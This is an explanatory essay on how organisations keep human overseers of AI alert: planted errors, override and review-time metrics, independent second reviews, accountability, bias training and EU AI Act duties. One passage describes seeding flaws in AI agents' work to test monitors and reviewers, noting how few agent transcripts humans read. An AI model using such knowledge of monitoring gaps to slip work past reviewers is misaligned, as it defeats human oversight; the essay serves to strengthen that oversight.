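*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The reliability of the scores is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication of a screener's performance.

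Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when more than 80% of screeners had seen fewer. Scores had risen by then, and a test can't separate good screeners from average ones if nearly everyone catches nearly everything. Scores may have risen because screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images.

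The scores did predict how well screeners performed in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it were almost 50% higher for screeners who scored one standard deviation higher, which is like going from a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so an organisation should assume that a catch rate for planted errors overstates the rate for real ones.

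Some of the false images are easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. An office that invents wrong recommendations runs the same risk, and can reduce it by reusing errors the AI has actually made.

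Planting errors may also help people catch real ones, because people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulated video surveillance task in which people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and about 25% when threats were more frequent. More frequent targets can make people more likely to raise false alarms, which is another reason to plant correct cases.

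AI companies could use seeded errors to test their whole system of review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. One estimate in the paper implies that people read only about one in every one to two million transcripts, the records of what an AI did. If the monitors flag the wrong transcripts, even a perfect reviewer will miss most of the flaws, and testing only the reviewer won't reveal the problem.

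*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking real defects as well, including how severe they were, how long they took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. Nobody can recognise these defects as tests, because they are real. But if a company reviews its riskiest work most closely, that work may contain more defects than the rest even though review helps. Choosing at random which outputs get closer review would allow a fair comparison between levels of review.

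### Override rates and review times

Planting errors takes effort, but most software already records how long a reviewer spent on a case and whether she overrode the AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that don't get longer when the agent's work gets more complex, and disagreement that declines over time.

These signs are ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer overrides half of an AI's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she makes 68 overrides. That number falls to 44 if the AI improves and is wrong in only 50 cases, and to 43 if the AI stays the same but she becomes careless and catches only a quarter of its errors. Her manager can't tell from the override rate which has happened, but could find out by seeding errors and measuring whether she still catches 50% of them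 or only 25%.

Fatigue can also raise or lower the override rate. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, clinicians accepted fewer of a computer's reminders as they received more of them. Tired clinicians could ignore a reminder with little effort, whereas the easiest response for a tired developer is to approve an agent's request.

A long review is not necessarily a good one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who supervised a coding agent and recorded their actions, gaze and physical signs such as arousal. When the agent's code contained a defect that produced no visible failure, people often missed it and felt highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it, so all of them would appear hard at work in a log of their activity.

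A sudden change in review times or override rates is therefore a good reason to look more closely, for instance by planting more errors, but poor grounds for disciplining anyone.

### Breaks, rotation and unaided work

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they rest or do another task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions at an airport for four months. They compared 19 screeners who followed the usual limit with 22 who could continue for up to an hour.

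In the longer sessions, screeners caught a stable share of false threats when the workload was low or average, and a declining share only when it was high. They also got faster as a session went on, whatever the workload, so shorter reviews were not always worse. But screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and averaged 35 minutes. The data for later minutes therefore come mainly from sessions in which they still felt alert, which may have hidden some of the decline.

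An earlier airport study they cite also found that detection declined only under heavy load. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. So an organisation might protect accuracy better by limiting how fast cases arrive than by imposing the same break on everyone.

Other evidence on breaks is mixed. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) found no difference between screeners who took breaks and those who didn't during an hour of simulated screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers of mammograms mostly improved as they worked, perhaps because they decide how long to look at each image. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes research on how long people should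 work without a break as often contradictory. Breaks can still be worthwhile for the staff's sake, even where they don't improve accuracy.

Rotation moves overseers between tasks, or between working with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks. At first, everyone detected few of the automation's failures. Some people then took over the engine task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over.

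It is encouraging that such a short spell of unaided work improved attention, though we can't tell from this whether the benefit lasts for months. Regularly handling some cases without AI might also slow the loss of skill, and it gives an organisation a baseline to compare with decisions made using AI.

### Who checks, and what the job rewards

Role separation means that the person who approves an AI's output doesn't benefit from its approval. A developer whose bonus depends on finishing a feature by Friday has a reason not to check the agent's code closely, even if he has no bias about machines.

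Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much independent assignment and pay would have achieved without the rechecks. The auditors also knew what a truthful reading was, whereas a person overseeing AI may sincerely believe a wrong output is right.

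Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets that reward volume and rewarding careful oversight instead. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment provides some support for this, since money and immediate feedback together made people reject more of the AI's wrong answers. An organisation can provide such feedback on planted cases.

A reward for oversight has to account for both accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. If a manager pays an official a bonus for every planted error he catches, he can earn the most by rejecting everything. If the manager instead plants ten wrong and ten right recommendations, adds a point for each wrong one the official overrides and subtracts a point for each right one he overrides, he scores zero whether he rejects everything or accepts everything. He can then gain only by telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

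### Does a second reviewer help?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a second person review the AI's work when the action is important. The second review adds less if both reviewers miss the same errors. In the crew study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs made as many errors as people working alone.

Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they don't influence each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The workers in Beck's emissions-checking experiment, for example, caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors about the reporting rules. Suppose two such workers separately check material containing 50 errors of each kind. The table compares this pair with a pair made up of one such worker and a specialist who catches 50% of the spelling errors and 70% of the reporting-rule errors.

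| Who checks | Spelling errors missed | Rule errors missed | Total missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 9.0 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Two similar workers | 1.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| A worker and a specialist | 4.5 | 10.4 | 14.9 |

If every error were equally hard to catch, two similar workers would miss about 19. They miss 25 because most of the errors one misses are also hard for the other. The specialist catches only slightly more errors than a worker does (60% compared with 56.5%), but adding her helps far more than adding a second worker because she is good at catching different errors.

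In a 1986 study, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then tested each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

A second reviewer is also less useful if she knows what the first one decided. In 2021 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital, where policy often required two nurses to check a dose. The nurses nearly always complied, but the second nurse usually knew what answer to expect. These checks did not reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, though those nurses may have been more careful anyway.

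The second reviewer should therefore not see the first reviewer's decision, and should not see the AI's answer at first. If both reviewers start from the same AI suggestion, it can lead them to the same mistake. An organisation that can't do this for every case would probably learn more from a few independent reviews than from having a second person sign off on every decision.

### Having to justify a decision

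Organisations often try to make people more careful by holding them accountable for their decisions. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read evidence about a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They were swayed by whichever side's evidence they read first, unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them after they had read the evidence didn't help, presumably because they had already formed a view and could simply defend it.

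Accountability can also reduce automation bias. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of it among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It matters what people have to answer for, because an official who has to justify only the size of his backlog has a reason to check less.

The effect was harder to produce in professionals. In a 1998 simulation by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals already feel accountable. Pilots who felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

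Asking reviewers for written reasons can also make automation bias worse if they have to give them only when they override the AI, as many systems require. In Beck's experiment, people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting them took more work. An organisation can avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer followed the AI, and by telling reviewers about the sample before they start.

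In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they don't know what their audience believes, and tend to move towards the audience's view when they do. An official who has to explain himself to the manager who bought the AI system may find it safest to agree with the system.

### Two air-defence systems

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army and Navy organised work with similar technology. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS systems both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without a human order if operators allow it.

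| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | Preference for human decisions |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills at the expense of judgement | Warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
| Identifying a target | Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors took part, even in automatic mode |
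| Accidents described | Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003, with three deaths | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a target that the system had wrongly identified. This was a commission error that the human approval step did not prevent. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

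The crew of the USS Vincennes made a different mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were already fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack, so they may have taken the aircraft for the threat they expected. More scepticism towards AEGIS would not have helped, because its information was correct.

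The comparison shows that organisations can use similar machines in very different ways, and that neither approach eliminates fatal errors. It can't show which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart in different circumstances, and Kahn and colleagues chose them because they were disasters. Kahn and colleagues also don't report how many targets each system handled without error. The services had different reasons for their rules, since an operator facing a ballistic missile may have very little time to decide. To estimate the effect of doctrine or training, researchers would need to vary one of them and test crews on the same simulated attacks.

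### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. A manager who collects review times to detect fatigue can later use them to decide whom to dismiss. Staff who suspect this may stop reporting that they are tired, so the organisation loses information it needs.

They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Officials judged on review time can leave a file open without reading it, and those judged on override rate can reject a few harmless recommendations each week. Colleagues can also warn one another about seeded errors. These are harder to game than review times, but only while they look like real errors.

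Reporting results for a team reduces both problems and requires fewer planted cases per person. Some individual failures are still too serious to ignore. In those cases, an organisation can plant more cases for that person before it draws a conclusion. It should tell staff in advance what it records, who sees the records and when it deletes them.

### A protocol for a benefits office

Suppose ten officials each decide 20 claims a day, and an AI recommends whether to investigate each claim. In a month of 20 working days, the team decides about 4,000 claims, which takes 1,000 hours at about 15 minutes per claim. The office could combine the measures as follows.

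| Step | Bias or failure it targets |
|---|---|
| Each official reads the file and records a view before opening the recommendation | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| The software hides the recommendation for a random 5% of claims | Unnoticed influence and loss of skill |
| Each official receives ten planted wrong recommendations and ten known right ones a month, then feedback on each | Automation bias, and general suspicion of the AI |
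| A second official decides a random 2% of claims without seeing the first decision or the recommendation | Confirmation bias when official and AI agree on a wrong answer |
| Officials explain a few randomly chosen decisions a month to a colleague from another team, including decisions that followed the AI | Accepting a recommendation because it needs no justification |
| The office caps daily claims and moves officials to other work when claims arrive too fast | Fatigue |
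| Someone with no responsibility for the backlog runs the tests and reports results by team | Pressure to approve quickly |

The planted claims take about 50 hours a month and the second decisions another 20, so together they add 7% to the team's work. The office has to provide that time by hiring staff or reducing the number of claims. Otherwise officials will have to read every file faster, which will cause some of the errors the protocol is supposed to detect.

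After three months, the office will have results from 300 wrong recommendations and 300 right ones. Suppose that officials overrode 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 12. If the AI is right in 90% of claims and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the break-even ratio is 9, so review seems to improve accuracy.

The margin is less certain than it looks. With 300 claims, the true rate of wrongful overrides could easily be 8%, and officials may catch only 40% of real errors if those are harder to spot than the planted ones. The ratio of the catch rate to the wrongful override rate would then be 5, and review would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful override, before counting the officials' time.

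## Should overseers be trained against these biases?

The benefits office could also spend some of those hours on training. The argument that it should, and that every other organisation with overseers should do the same, needs six premises:

1. The biases cause enough errors among real overseers to matter.
2. Overseers don't correct the biases unaided.
3. Training changes what overseers do, and not only what they know.
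4. The change lasts, and carries over to new systems and new kinds of error.
5. Training helps overseers catch more errors than it adds by making them reject right outputs.
6. No other measure would do more for the same cost.

Each premise can be true of some overseers and false of others, so an argument for training radiologists may not apply to judges.

### Errors outside the laboratory

Most experiments on overseers contain far more AI errors than normal work does, so they are a poor guide to how much harm the biases cause in practice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence from public agencies. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention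 rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The police trusted the machine too much, but the judges trusted their risk scores too little. A course that warned judges about automation bias could lead them to detain even more people. Some overrides may have been justified, because a judge has to consider things that a risk score leaves out. Still, an organisation has to find out whether its overseers trust the system too much or too little before it chooses a course. Some overseers may need little correction. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

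Overseers can correct themselves if they find out about their mistakes, which developers often do and benefits officials often don't. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for research on their users to keep up. This speed also counts against training, because a course on today's agents may soon be out of date.

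### From knowing to doing

There is better evidence for practice with failures than for explanation. Short texts and warnings had mixed results, while the Berlin trainees who experienced a failure during practice checked more thoroughly and seem to have made fewer of the errors they had practised on. None of these trials followed trained professionals back into their daily work.

The evidence is weakest on whether the effects of training last and transfer. The debiasing game's effect lasted for weeks, but the game did not involve AI. The effect of the Berlin training did not transfer from missed alarms to wrong diagnoses.

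An organisation can make up for fading by repeating the training. Suppose a session raises the share of errors that overseers catch by 10 percentage points, half of the remaining gain fades every three months, and each new session restores the gain in full. Annual sessions would then give an average gain of about 3.4 points over the year, and quarterly sessions about 7.2. Repetition does not solve the problem of transfer, which requires new examples.

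### Errors caught and errors added

The break-even rule for overriding an AI also applies to the change that training makes. If training raises the share of wrong outputs that overseers override by Δw, and the share of right outputs that they override by Δr, it improves accuracy on a yes/no task only if

Δw / Δr > p / (1 − p),

where *p* is again the share of outputs that are right. If Δr is zero or negative, any increase in *w* is a gain.

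In the trial with Estonian pupils, ChatGPT was right half the time, so the required ratio was 1. The text raised rejections of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and rejections of right answers by about 18, a ratio of 0.4, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. The general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment met the requirement because it reduced overreliance without clearly increasing underreliance.

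The requirement is much stricter when the AI is usually right. The benefits office decides about 48,000 claims a year, and its AI is right in 90% of them. If half a day of practice raises the officials' catch rate from 60% to 65%, they will catch 240 more errors a year. But if they also override one more correct recommendation in every hundred, they will add 432 errors, and the training will do net harm unless a missed error is at least 1.8 times as serious as a wrongful override. If the two errors are equally serious, the training will do net harm once wrongful overrides rise by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the training trials were far too small to detect a rise of that size, so they can't show that training would meet the requirement in a real office.

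### What the hours would buy elsewhere

Half a day of practice for ten officials takes 40 hours. In that time, a second official could review 160 claims that the first officials had already checked. The AI would be wrong on about 16 of them. The first officials would have missed about 6 of those errors, and the second would catch about 4 of the 6 if first and second reviewers miss errors independently. The ten officials would catch as many extra errors over a year if practice raised their catch rate by 0.1 percentage points.

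One training session can affect thousands of decisions, so the hours it takes are seldom a good reason to refuse it. The risk that trained overseers will wrongly override the AI matters more.

Changing the task, for example by having officials record a view before they see the recommendation, can add as little work as practice does if they already read each file. But recording a view first had mixed results in trials, so it is not clearly better than practice.

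The crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues comes closest to comparing training directly with an alternative. Training reduced commission errors, but adding a second crew member, which would cost far more, did not. The other trials tested either training or a change to the task, so the evidence doesn't show whether another measure would do more than training for the same cost.

### Training as a standard requirement

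Training takes little time, so even a small improvement would be a good reason to give it to everyone who oversees AI. It is also fairer to overseers, because someone who has to answer for a decision should know how the system might mislead her and what mistakes it usually makes. Without practice, she may first see the system fail while she is treating a real patient.

The European Parliament took a similar view while lawmakers were preparing the EU's AI Act. In an opinion quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), it called for oversight "based on appropriate training", together with safer design, to overcome automation bias.

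Training can be worthwhile without eliminating automation bias, so Green's objection that it can only reduce some aspects of the bias is weak on its own. A better objection is that a universal requirement would encourage the least useful kind of training, because an employer can easily prove that staff watched a video but needs much more effort to show that they can recognise a wrong output.

Supporters could respond by requiring overseers to pass a test that includes both planted errors and correct outputs, rather than complete a set number of hours of training. Including correct outputs would expose courses that only make people suspicious. The rule would also then require performance rather than training, so an employer might meet it by changing the task instead of training overseers.

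### Training beside other changes

Mitchell and colleagues include training among six groups of measures and argue that no single measure is enough. They recommend teaching overseers which errors to expect, how to check claims against other evidence, and how to notice when their own attention is flagging. They would also add monitoring, since tired people may not notice that they are tired.

The effects of training and working conditions can depend on each other. To catch an error, an overseer has to examine the output closely and recognise what is wrong with it. In the table, the share of errors she catches is the chance that she examines the output closely multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the error.

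| | Examines 30% of outputs closely | Examines 80% of outputs closely |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 50% of the errors she examines | 15% | 40% |
| Recognises 80% of the errors she examines | 24% | 64% |

Training that improves her recognition from 50% to 80% adds 9 percentage points if she is rushed, but 24 if she has time to look. Giving her more time adds 25 points without training and 40 with it. An employer who offers a course without giving her more time therefore loses much of the course's benefit.

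Advocates of universal training can reply that this is a reason to train people and improve their conditions, not to delay training. They can also complain that a list of six groups of measures doesn't tell a small organisation where to start. The table suggests that if raising either factor by 10 points costs the same, the organisation should start with the lower one, because the gain is then multiplied by the higher one.

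Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs would make most of these measures unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but point out that users rarely study every detail, that an explanation can become an anchor, and that no interface can fully remove the fatigue of a long session. Critics of oversight policies could still object that a long list of safeguards might make an unsuitable system look safe.

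### Training as cover for a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and other official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection any of these policies promise, so the policies create a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

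His clearest example of blame is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A short warning with that figure might have helped the detective, but it would not have explained why the department used the system at all.

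Training can do harm if it leads an agency to adopt an AI that, even with oversight, results in more errors than officials make alone. Suppose officials working alone make 60 errors per 1,000 decisions, and an AI makes 100. Untrained overseers would correct 30 of the AI's errors, leaving 70, and trained overseers would correct 35, leaving 65. Training therefore helps if the agency would use the AI anyway, but if the agency adopts the AI only because overseers will be trained, errors rise from 60 to 65.

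Some practitioners are equally critical of training inside companies. An article on the legal site Mondaq says memos that tell people to "review carefully" are "theater". It describes automation bias as a predictable response to a system that really is reliable, such as one that is right 99.7% of the time. A reviewer of that system would have to be 332 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one for her overrides to do as much good as harm, if accepting a wrong output were as serious as overriding a right one. A memo doesn't help her do that, because it gives her no way to tell which outputs are wrong.

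The article recommends random manual checks outside the normal queue, audits to catch right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and clear rules for stopping an agent. These measures also require skill. A developer can't stop an agent "when something looks even slightly wrong" unless he can recognize the signs of a problem, and practice could teach him to do that.

Supporters of training can also challenge the claim that oversight can't work. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is plausible for a risk score, but not for a quoted contract clause, which is quick to check. He also accepts that research will probably improve oversight somewhat, and he includes operator training among the measures researchers should evaluate. A record of good training and careful testing could also protect an overseer from blame, by showing that even well-prepared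 people miss the system's errors.

He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. The proposal allows for training overseers if tests show that the training works. It is a strong rule for new systems, but many agencies already use AI, and their overseers need help while those agencies gather evidence. An agency can train them now without treating the training as proof that the system is safe.

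### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Three of its articles bear on training.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff |
| 14(4)(b) | Providers of high-risk systems | Supplying the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias |
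| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 26 requires "necessary" training but does not define what is necessary or mention automation bias. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. For example, it sets no maximum number of cases per overseer.

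The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules. It weakened Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*. It now requires them to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Nor does a company have to show that its staff learned anything. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

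Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many public services, instead of 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, instead of 2 August 2027.

The benefits official would probably come under the 2027 date and the radiologist under the 2028 date. The developer's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, in which case only Article 4 applies.

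If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that keeps an older system unchanged may therefore not have to assign trained overseers under Article 26 until then.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements for AI in products, including Article 14, where other safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26. For machinery, the Commission must instead write requirements matching Article 14 into the machinery rules, but the Omnibus does not require it to do the same for Article 26.

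### One bias, and only awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier wrote before the Omnibus, but their criticism still applies because the wording of Articles 14 and 26 has not changed. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and they found no explanation for this in its legislative history. Overseers may also be prone to confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, and measures against automation bias could make them reject too many correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes made by deferring to machines, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit is harmed whether the overseer overrode a correct output or accepted a wrong one.

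The Act also calls for awareness of the bias but does not require reducing it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice in the manual is still not enough to comply, because Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". The experiments support their concern, since people who knew that an AI made mistakes often still followed them.

Their third criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can change the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer gets and how much time she has. They argue that Article 26 should therefore oblige deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias too, as far as they control its causes. Article 26 doesn't explicitly include this duty, and a court might disagree.

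Regulators would also struggle to prove a breach. A single wrong decision can't show that an overseer was biased, and people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. An overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't necessarily use that threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that may reveal hurried decisions.

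They propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases. They would ideally have organisations test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. Planting errors to see whether overseers catch them would be cheaper.

Complying with the AI Act may not be enough to satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. So an agency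 can't rely on an official's training certificate if the official nearly always follows the score.

### Who has most and least to gain

Training should help most where an overseer can check the output against other evidence, has time to do so, and sees the same recognisable kinds of error recur. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of overseer. The ratings are judgements based on the six premises, not measured effects.

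| Overseer | Likely gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Junior radiologist with a new AI system | High | She can check its marks against the image, and novices are more easily misled |
| Contract reviewer who checks an AI's quotations | High | She can find invented or misused clauses quickly once she knows to look |
| Developer who approves an agent's commands | Moderate | He can learn which commands destroy data, but not what a vague request will do |
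| Very experienced radiologist | Lower | She already resists more wrong suggestions, though she may not notice subtler influence |
| Benefits official with two minutes per file | Low | He can't read the evidence and rarely learns whether he was right |
| Judge who already overrides too often | Possibly negative | A course on automation bias could make him override even more |

An organisation can test which remedy its overseers need. It could collect AI errors that earlier reviewers missed, mix them with correct outputs, and randomly divide overseers who have not seen these cases into three groups. The first group would work under normal conditions, the second would have as much time as it needed, and the third would have the same extra time plus practice with similar errors.

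If extra time alone is enough for overseers to catch the errors, the organisation should reduce their workload. If only those who practised catch more errors without rejecting many more correct outputs, it should offer that training and give overseers time to use it. If no group finds the errors, the case files may lack the evidence overseers need, and the organisation should supply it, improve the AI or stop using the AI for those decisions.
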